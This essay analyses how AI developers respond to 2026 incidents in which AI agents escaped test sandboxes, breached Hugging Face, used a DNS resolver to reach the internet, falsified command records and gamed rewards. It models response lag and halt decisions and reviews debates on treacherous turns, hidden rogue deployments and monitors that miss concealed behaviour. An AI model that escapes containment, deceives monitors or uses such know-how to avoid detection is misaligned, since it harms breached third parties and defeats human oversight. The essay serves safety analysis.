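In June 2026, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's responders worked out what its agents were doing and let the test continue. Such a warning helps only if people can act on it before an attempt succeeds, but a halt may also stop useful work.

### What can happen during the response lag

Let R be the response lag in minutes, counted from the first noticed failure. If m agents each make r attempts a minute, they will make m × r × R attempts in that time. The chance that at least one of them works is

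1 − (1 − p)^(m r R)

If p = 0.001, each agent makes one attempt a minute, and the lag is 30 minutes, the chance is about 3% for one agent and 95% for 100 agents. The table gives the chance for other lags. Its last column uses 700 agents, about as many as attacked Hugging Face.

| Response lag | 1 agent | 100 agents | 700 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | 14% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 hour | 6% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
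| 30 minutes | 3% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 35 seconds | 0.06% | 6% | 34% |

To keep the chance below 5%, the defender has to stop the work within 51 attempts. That allows 51 minutes with one agent but only 31 seconds with 100. Nobody can read an alert, work out what it means and act on it in 31 seconds, so with many parallel agents, either a program has to stop the work or the agents have to make fewer attempts.

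Cutting the number of attempts by some factor helps exactly as much as cutting the response time by the same factor, because only the product of m, r and R matters. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tendency of the company's models to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym tests can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. If they then made a hundredth as many attempts, the 95% in the table would fall to 3% without a faster response. OpenAI designed this measurement itself after the incident, so the gain could be smaller in situations the company didn't anticipate.

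### Weighing the harm against a mistaken halt

Legitimate agents fail all the time, so a company that stopped work at every failure would get very little done. Let

- q be the probability that the failures come from a real search for a way in or out,
- S be the chance that such a search succeeds if the work continues,
- H be the harm that a success would do, and
- C be the cost of halting work that was harmless.

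It is better to stop when the expected harm from continuing is greater than the expected cost of a mistaken halt:

q × S × H > (1 − q) × C

This leaves out the cost of halting a real search, on the assumption that the results of such a run are worth little anyway.

Suppose a company gets an alert about a test with 100 agents and must either pause the test for a day or let it run. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the agents are looking for a way out. If they are, each will make one attempt a minute with a one-in-a-million chance of success, so the 144,000 attempts in a day have a 13% chance of at least one success. A breach would do $10 million of harm, and a needless pause would cost $100,000.

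The expected harm from continuing is 0.2 × 0.134 × $10 million, or about $268,000. The expected cost of a mistaken halt is 0.8 × $100,000, or $80,000, so the company should stop the test. All these figures are invented, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| What changes | Expected harm from continuing | Expected cost of a mistaken halt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $268,000 | $80,000 | Stop |
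| Success chance ten times higher | $1,526,000 | $80,000 | Stop |
| Success chance ten times lower, or 10 agents instead of 100 | $29,000 | $80,000 | Continue |
| 2% chance that the search is real | $27,000 | $98,000 | Continue |
| Breach does $1 million of harm | $27,000 | $80,000 | Continue |
| Pause costs $500,000 | $268,000 | $400,000 | Continue |

The chance of success, p, is probably the hardest to estimate. Before any attempt has worked, a guess at p could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is more than enough to reverse the decision. The harm is nearly as uncertain. But the company can look up what a day of idle machines costs, and people in a meeting may well give that known cost more weight than the two guesses.

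An investigation can improve the estimate of q within hours. On 27 June, the responders had already traced the port sweep to OpenAI's agents, which put q close to 1. The expected loss from a mistaken halt was then close to zero, so continuing made sense only if they thought serious harm was very unlikely.

The cost of a halt is the easiest figure to change. If the company could stop only the suspicious run, at a cost of $10,000, stopping would be the better choice in every row of the table. Tools that halt one kind of test without disturbing the rest are therefore valuable even if they are no faster, because they make an unnecessary halt less expensive.

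A company can use the same calculation to decide whether to pause before or after it investigates. With the figures above, pausing first is better if q is above roughly 7%. This threshold is about the same for a half-hour pause as for a day-long one, because the expected harm and the cost both grow with time, although a fixed cost of restarting the work would raise it for short pauses. A team should therefore pause first if one in five of its alarms is real, but investigate first if only one in a thousand is.

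The people deciding may also leave out most of H, because a halt delays their own experiment, while a breach may mainly harm someone else, as it did Hugging Face.

### Why people continue past failures that did no harm

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known study of such a decision. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through.

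Engineers had known since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, that hot gas sometimes damaged the O-rings. The design didn't allow for this damage. They calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, noted that a second ring sat behind the first, and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights had damaged rings but no disaster, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, they widened the range they considered acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

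In Vaughan's account, most of the people involved followed the procedures, and the warnings looked ambiguous or routine to them at the time. She rejects the common explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. They couldn't prove that cold was the problem, NASA managers challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's management withdrew the recommendation.

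The shuttle's 24 flights without losing a crew were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because that record is compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. The engineers also looked mainly at the flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights and found damage on every one of the coldest launches but on only a few of the warmer ones.

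A long run of harmless failures may be even less reassuring with AI agents than with O-rings, because an agent can learn from a failure and pass on what it learned.

OpenAI hasn't explained why its staff advised against stopping the run on 27 June, so we can't be sure that normalization was the reason. Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which the division of work within an organisation keeps people from seeing the whole pattern. That may fit better, because OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the message board that their responders had found.

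Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) has a clearer example of people explaining warnings away. The company's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, some of which rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

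Anthropic also gives an example of stopping early. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Neither habit had harmed anyone, but Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. It knew in advance that it would lose little by acting on the warning, which presumably made the decision easier.

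Teams can decide beforehand what should trigger a halt. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security consultancy IANS recommends setting thresholds for activity such as scanning and attempts to get around controls, and preparing a response to each. Thresholds set before the first failure don't rise as people get used to failures, but people can still waive them. NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the booster joint in 1985 and then waived it for flight after flight.

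### The response rules of 2026

Under its August 2026 rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when its automated monitoring finds something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

This means staff now need a reason to continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop. But the work still runs while they investigate, and the two periods could add up to an hour, which is ample time for 100 agents to succeed according to the first table.

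On 18 August, OpenAI said it required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement also covered every other use with tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a lot to use on alerts if nobody can act on them in time.

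Other parts were still plans in August. OpenAI was developing severity levels to match responses to behaviour, and tools to halt every test of a given kind. It was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. OpenAI described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as an "end goal".

Anthropic's measures of 31 August include a program that stops the work before anyone investigates. It checks whether an agent is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm interrupts only one task, so C is small, and the response lag is close to zero for any attempt the program detects.

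The program can also block an attempt that would have worked, because it acts before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose it recognises only half of all attempts, each with p = 0.001. Most agents would then make only one or two attempts, and 100 agents would have less than a 10% chance of even one success between them, however long the test lasted. This assumes that the program's misses are independent and that nobody restarts the agents. The program gives no protection against a kind of attempt that it consistently misses.

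By the end of August, Anthropic was running this program in its internal cyber evaluations and a similar one in higher-risk training environments, modified to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused for manual review, and others until an updated version of the program was ready. Anthropic has also asked outside testers to use monitors that end an exercise when a model leaves its permitted scope. Anthropic gives no rates for false alarms or missed attempts.

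Hugging Face's faster paging addresses the weekend delay in July. But Hugging Face was the target, and a target can only cut off the access an attacker is using. The company running the agents can stop them from trying again elsewhere.

### The test of 20 September

OpenAI's new rules soon applied to a real case. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was working on an information-search task without internet access. It could still reach a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and a gap in the filtering let it use the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its security improvements in August.

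According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection was far better than in May and June, but the response took five times as long as the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm.

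The 15-minute figure may also make the monitor look better than it was. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that a later review found the monitor had failed to flag other attempts to use the same route. If that is right, the chance d of noticing an attempt was well below 1, even for a method the monitor could recognise.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided not to resume training the model involved. Training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Such an expensive response to some messages to a chatbot suggests that after July OpenAI thought a small escape might lead to much more harm than it had previously assumed.

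On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. Each job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
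4. If a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order, because the system stores permissions briefly to handle the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it returns. In mid-November, The Insider reported that this rule already covered research on frontier models and would reach the rest within days.

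A working Control Room could have cut the response lag on 20 September from two and a half hours to under four minutes, if the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a stop. Control Room wouldn't have shortened the 15 minutes before the alert. The 35 seconds are OpenAI's own figure, and neither Raj nor The Insider describes Control Room stopping a real escape.

Stopping a model also doesn't remove what its agents have left behind. In July, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds and could have kept running after the agents stopped. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator control. A complete halt therefore has to include a search for anything the agents left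 behind, which takes much longer than 35 seconds.

### Who noticed the other incidents

Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes a problem that OpenAI's staff noticed during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it found a weakness in its sandbox and submitted the results to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

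*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company's existing tests had not captured such failures. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from what it had seen, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. After a pause, the user decides whether to continue. This may be a weakness, because the user is the person who most wants the task finished.

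This was a sensible response to a warning, but it covered only part of the company. No such monitor had been running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI connected to its own agents on 20 July, the same day it published the account.

On 28 July, security monitoring at the UK's AISI detected unusual data transfers from one of its own evaluations of an OpenAI model. The model had used real outside accounts and put a server holding exploit files on the public internet. OpenAI reports that the arrangement didn't work and that there is no evidence of any real DNS resolver contacting the server. AISI stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. This is one of the few cases in which people stopped the work while at least part of the attempt was still failing. The hour doesn't include any time the model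 was active before detection, and that time is not given.

Anthropic discovered its own problem retrospectively, after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to investigate. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside testing environment had been open to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

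The delay was longer in Australia. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal in June and that the authorities heard about it in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. A rule that allows 30 minutes after an alert doesn't help when three months pass before the target's owner knows there is something to investigate.

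Some of the evidence about US government sites came from outsiders. The research firm Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into the Education Department's civil rights website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this by late September, and the department found no sign that its website or databases were affected. OpenAI did confirm that agents had used developer keys found online to get data from the Census Bureau and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

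Transluce also found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, the same weekend as the DNS escape. Kahn could not get a comment from OpenAI. If Transluce is right, at least one more attempt took place under the new rules, and the first public report came from people without access to OpenAI's logs.

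## Judging what an absence of failures shows

Outsiders reported some of the attempts in September before OpenAI had confirmed them, so a company's silence may mean only that it hasn't noticed any attempts or hasn't disclosed them. A defender whose logs show no failed attempts may likewise have missed some. The absence of recorded failures is reassuring only if an attack would have produced many by now and somebody would probably have noticed at least one.

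### Updating on silence

Suppose an attack has produced n failures and the defender notices each one with probability d, independently of the others. The chance of noticing none of them is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each failure independently has a probability d = 0.01 of appearing in the log, the probability that none appears is about 0.00004 after 1,000 failures and 0.90 after ten. A log that shows no failures is therefore very strong evidence against a search that has already failed 1,000 times, but almost none against an attacker who has failed ten times.

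A defender might start with a 2% chance that someone is searching the live system and has failed 1,000 times so far, a 2% chance that someone has rehearsed on a private copy and failed only ten times on the live system, and a 96% chance of no attack. If nobody notices anything, the defender updates by multiplying each starting chance by the chance of silence in that case, then dividing each result by the sum of all three. For the rehearsed attack, this gives 0.02 × 0.904 / 0.978, or about 1.8%.

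| | Before | Chance of silence | After silence | After silence, with a 10% chance that the sensor is blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live search, 1,000 failures | 2% | 0.00004 | 0.0001% | 0.2% |
| Rehearsed attack, 10 live failures | 2% | 0.90 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| No attack | 96% | 1 | 98.2% | 97.9% |

An absence of failed attempts practically rules out a live search, but a rehearsed attack remains about as likely as before. The overall chance of an attack falls only from 4% to 1.8%, and nearly all of the remaining chance comes from rehearsed attacks, which logs are bad at detecting.

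The number n includes only the failures so far. If a live search began this morning and has failed 50 times, there is a 61% chance that no one has noticed it, and the defender should still think there is about a 1.2% chance that such a search is under way.

The last column of the table does not assume independence. It allows a 10% chance that the only sensor misses every attempt, in which case further failures make no difference. The live search is then more than 2,000 times as likely as under the simple formula. Most of the difference comes from the 10% figure, which the defender has probably never estimated.

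A defender can check whether a sensor works by making harmless failed attempts on purpose. If a working sensor has a d = 0.01 chance of detecting each attempt, it has a 95% chance of detecting at least one of 300. But this tests only the kinds of failure that the defender thinks of. For example, a test using refused requests would not have shown who was watching the message board at OpenAI, because the server accepted the agents' posts.

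AI monitors may also share a blind spot. One of the AI agents that read transcripts for Wijk and colleagues described a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious, and a second agent thought the first might have overstated the problem. If two such agents found nothing, that would be much weaker evidence than if two independent people found nothing.

Outsiders face an extra difficulty because they usually hear only what a company publishes. On 23 July 2026, Willison wrote that he was puzzled by how OpenAI had missed what was happening. Its staff had noticed quite a lot, but outsiders learned this only from OpenAI's August report.

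### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The same reasoning applies to AI systems in general. If a system with dangerous goals would first fail visibly many times, years without such failures would be good evidence of safety.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a decline in failures might not show that an AI is safe. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Investigators blame poor judgement by the AI, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, find it cooperative, and let it out, with disastrous results.

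Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. In its best-known form, the argument has four premises:

1. The AI's goals differ from what its makers want.
2. It understands that they would shut it down or change it if they found out.
3. It can behave well for as long as it needs to.
4. It eventually becomes strong enough that nobody can stop it.

If all four hold, good behaviour while the AI is weak is almost no evidence of what it will do later. The argument depends on insight, because the AI has to work out without trying that an early takeover attempt would fail. It then makes no failed attempts, so n in the formula above is zero and the chance of seeing no failures is 1, however good the detection is.

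A visible failure could also mislead engineers. An AI that expected them to build a successor with similar goals might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way. The engineers would shut it down, believe they had learned something valuable, and trust the next system more.

In the other variation, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives useful answers and earns money until it becomes capable enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before then, even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong.

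### The sordid stumble

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagreed with Bostrom, arguing that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it becomes good enough at deception to hide them. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) named this view the "sordid stumble" in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*.

Goertzel's first premise is that pretending to have human values is harder than having them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". His second is that an AI will do something people dislike before it has learned both that they dislike it and how to fake the behavior they prefer. His third is that people will still be smarter than the AI and in control of it at this stage, so they will detect its lies and reprogram it or shut it down.

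This argument depends on search. A beginner at lying has to practise, and people can catch its early, failed attempts. Goertzel was also optimistic that an AI wouldn't need to lie. His paper *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if it learns them through interaction while its intelligence grows towards human level.

Baum and colleagues point out that the dispute concerns only the AI's side of the problem. Whether a lie succeeds also depends on how hard people are looking, so a clumsy liar may succeed and a skilled one may fail. The stumble provides failures, but their value as a warning also depends on d.

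A quiet test is much more reassuring under one view than under the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system has bad goals. If such a system would give itself away in 90% of tests, as the stumble might suggest, a quiet test reduces that chance to about 2%. If it would do so in only 5% of tests, the chance is still 19%. Baum and colleagues handle disagreements of this kind by weighting each expert's estimate. With equal weights, the chance here is about 12%.

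Armstrong co-wrote a post arguing that an AI could learn to manipulate people without ever telling a clumsy first lie. In the post's example, a newsfeed earns a reward whenever a reader labels a story "unbiased". By trying different selections on a huge number of readers, the system might find that one blatantly biased story makes some people label the twenty stories around it as unbiased. It then generalises from the readers who are easiest to manipulate to the rest. It selects stories to earn the label from the beginning, and never decides to start lying.

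I think the newsfeed example is a serious problem for the stumble, because the newsfeed learns by search and still gives no warning. It fails constantly, but each failure is only a reader clicking "biased", which the designers expected. One reader of the post replied that developers could put the AI in a test world with simulated people, where they could recognise manipulation. That would help with kinds of manipulation developers already know to look for.

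### Yudkowsky and Christiano on learning from failure

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, argues that people won't get a chance to correct the most important failure. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system with roughly the full range of human abilities or more. Alignment means getting such a system to act as its makers intend, although Yudkowsky would accept one that doesn't kill everyone.

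He starts from the claim that an unaligned system at a dangerous level of ability would kill everyone, so its makers have to succeed on the "first critical try". They therefore have to train and test on systems too weak to be dangerous. But some problems may not appear at that level, or may come back after a first fix. He concludes that success in safe conditions is poor evidence about dangerous ones.

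Deception by AI systems may hide other problems. Yudkowsky reasons that if deception appears about as early as the average problem, roughly half of the problems will appear only after systems have begun to deceive their makers.

Yudkowsky's critical try depends on insight. His example of a task for a powerful AI is destroying all the world's GPUs (the chips that run most AI) so that nobody can build a dangerous system. He notes that the AI couldn't learn this from a thousand failed tries "because people will notice". He apparently accepts that a search conducted in the open would give a warning, but he thinks an AI able to do something so large will have learned how elsewhere.

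In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Adler explains the same point with spacecraft. A failed landing sets engineers back a few years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can then try again.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that the first critical try has to succeed but denies that nobody can learn from failures before it. His case has three main premises:

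1. Abilities improve gradually, without a sudden threshold at which an AI becomes able to improve itself.
2. Training constantly favours systems that do impressive things, so a system that hides its abilities will tend to lose out. Before any AI can do something catastrophic, another will have done something slightly less impressive.
3. Researchers can study deception deliberately, in weaker systems. If they solve it, they can then see the problems it was hiding.

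In this argument, researchers do most of the searching by trying things, failing and improving. The AI doesn't have to make any clumsy attempts of its own.

Christiano's second premise provides less warning than it may seem to. Training that rewards impressive work makes it harder for an AI to conceal what it can do, but doesn't make it reveal what it would do with more freedom. An AI could perform brilliantly at every task while waiting for that freedom. Christiano himself concedes that there won't necessarily be a "fire alarm" and that a catastrophe could well look like a sudden coup. He also expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it in time.

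A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be partly right. Progress might be gradual and predictable until AI can do research on its own, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. In that case, people would see many early failures but might still get no useful warning of the last step.

### What 2026 adds to the dispute

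The Hugging Face incident supports the first half of the sordid stumble. OpenAI's agents misbehaved for about nine weeks before the breach and left many traces. Their deception was also still clumsy. In some transcripts an agent appeared to run one command while running another, and the examples the investigators found looked like small, fairly obvious tests.

Goertzel's third premise, that people would step in, held up much less well. The people at OpenAI were in control, and by 27 June they understood a good part of what the agents were doing, but they let the test continue. After 2026, Baum and colleagues' warning about human effort looks more accurate than Goertzel's confidence.

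Bostrom's best-known version, in which an AI behaves well while it waits to become stronger, fits the incident poorly because these agents weren't doing that. His electrode example fits better, because the agents were trying to pass a test and breaking into another company looked like a way to do it. Visible failures don't refute the rest of his argument, since his story begins with a period of accidents that engineers correct.

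Yudkowsky's claim that problems can return after a first fix has some support. Agents soon got past OpenAI's rebuilt package server, and another agent got out in September. But the analogy is loose, because in July OpenAI had repaired a server rather than the agents' aims. His main claim remains untested, since nobody died and OpenAI was able to try again.

Christiano's expectation of gradual progress fits AISI's cyber tests fairly well, since models got further and further into a simulated network before one completed it. It is less clear which of the two men has predicted better overall. One participant in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) thinks Christiano has, but not by much. The same participant reports second-hand that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. A faster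 takeoff would leave less time between an instructive failure and a fatal one.

All this evidence comes from failures that somebody noticed. It shows that some AI systems fail visibly, but it can't show how many do, because a system that successfully hid its aims would not be in the record.

### Cotra's case that this may be the last warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, argued in a personal post, not on behalf of METR, that the attack was a major warning and might be the last clear one.

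Part of her case is how wrong she had been before she saw the evidence. Platformer reports that the investigation revealed more agents and message boards than she had known about, agents that gave up their own runs to help the others, and falsified command records. She had also been wrong about why the agents attacked.

Cotra compares this with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test to make it pass. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that lasted longer than any single agent. She estimates that this is more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover, which she thinks would begin inside an AI company.

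She describes how the rest might happen. If agents' ambition, cooperation and deception increased by about as much again, they might try to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside the company without its knowledge. She expects frontier agents to be capable of this within about six months. The hidden agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden agents might gain control of how it builds AI. By then, governments and armies would depend on the same systems.

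Cotra thinks the warning may be the last because the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and she sees no reason they couldn't have tried as hard to fool human investigators. Later agents may hide the evidence better, or companies may conceal the problem. In the terms used here, she expects d to fall while the agents' ability rises.

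*Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* agrees that this was as clear a warning as anyone could reasonably have hoped for, but complains that the attack ran for days without anyone noticing. If people overlooked a warning this clear for days, less clear ones are unlikely to help much.

Cotra's "more than half" is hard to assess because there is no agreed scale from cheating on a test to taking over the world. The later steps, such as controlling an army, also seem to require much more than the earlier ones, such as copying files within one company's network. Six months is too short for AI to acquire a large force of robots or a new kind of weapon. Cotra can answer that part of the objection, since her six months apply only to the ability to set up a rogue deployment. But the step from a rogue deployment to hard power remains the least supported part of her argument.

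Another reply is that the warning wasn't so exceptional. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new and asks why this one got people's attention. If similar incidents had happened before, there is less reason to expect them to stop. The September escape, which OpenAI's monitor caught, was also a warning. That counts against a literal reading of "last", although the escape was much less serious than the July attack.

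Cotra's claim seems too strong as a forecast but sensible as a basis for planning. A company that acts on this warning and then gets five more has lost some time and money, but if it waits for a clearer warning, it may never get one.

### When noticed failures are the only ones corrected

Even if the failures stop, developers will have trouble working out why. They can correct only the problems they notice, so each round of corrections removes the most visible ones and leaves the rest. The AI may be behaving better, or its bad behaviour may have become harder to see.

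The effect can occur without any intention to hide. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. A review has a 90% chance of noticing each obvious habit and a 10% chance of noticing each subtle one. In the table's first case, developers remove every habit they notice. In the second, half of their corrections only turn the habit into a subtle one.

| Review | Habits present if corrections work | Noticed | Habits present if half only hide the habit | Noticed |
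|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 9 | 75 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 41 | 4.5 | 69 | 7.3 |

When every correction works, the number noticed falls by 91%, but the number of habits falls by only 59%. When half the corrections only hide the habit, the number noticed still falls by 85%, but the number of habits falls by less than a third. The developers see only the "Noticed" columns, which look much the same in both cases.

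Armstrong warns in a footnote to his post that it would be disastrous to restart and tweak an AI after each alarm until the alarms stopped. The developer would be searching for an exploit on the AI's behalf, trying one version after another and keeping the first that got past the monitor.

Models may also learn from what people write about them. *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* raises the concern that later models will read about the Hugging Face attack, including how people detected it and responded, and use this to avoid detection. The accounts would also give them an example of how to coordinate. The concern is reasonable, although it would be very hard to keep one of the year's most discussed events out of all future training data.

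A related dispute is about what models might learn from OpenAI's decision to withdraw one of those involved. Some people suggested that a future agent would conclude that if it is going to misbehave, it had "better make it count". *Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed* replies that the agent would be wrong to conclude this. Whatever a model values in the world probably depends far more on whether anyone builds an unaligned superintelligence than on whether one model stays in use, and OpenAI kept the withdrawn model's weights (the numbers that define it). This is only moderately reassuring about what future agents will conclude, because the argument is about what they should conclude.

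Instead of only counting alarms, developers can keep a second monitor that never influences training or corrections. If the model's behaviour has improved, both monitors should flag fewer problems. If the model has only learned to avoid detection by the first, the second should keep flagging as many as before, unless it misses the same things.

Comparing two separate reviews can also give a rough estimate of the total number of problems, including those both missed. If the reviews find A and B problems, with C in common, and their chances of finding a problem are independent, the total is about A × B / C. In the example above, two reviews before any corrections would each find about 50 habits and share about 41, giving an estimate of 61 when the true number is 100. The estimate is too low because both reviews tend to miss the same subtle habits, but it does show that more remain.

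Developers could also run their newest detector on both old and recent transcripts to separate changes in behaviour from changes in detection. They could compare how a model behaves when it appears to believe that someone is watching with how it behaves when it doesn't. A large gap would suggest concealment, but a small gap would be weaker evidence against it, since the model might have recognised the test.

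Evidence that doesn't come from the developer's own monitors would be particularly useful. Strange network traffic, stolen passwords in use and complaints from other companies can all reveal attempts that the monitors missed. If these decline along with the monitors' alarms, the improvement is more likely to be real. If outsiders keep finding incidents while the developer's logs show few or none, the developer should suspect that the logs are incomplete.
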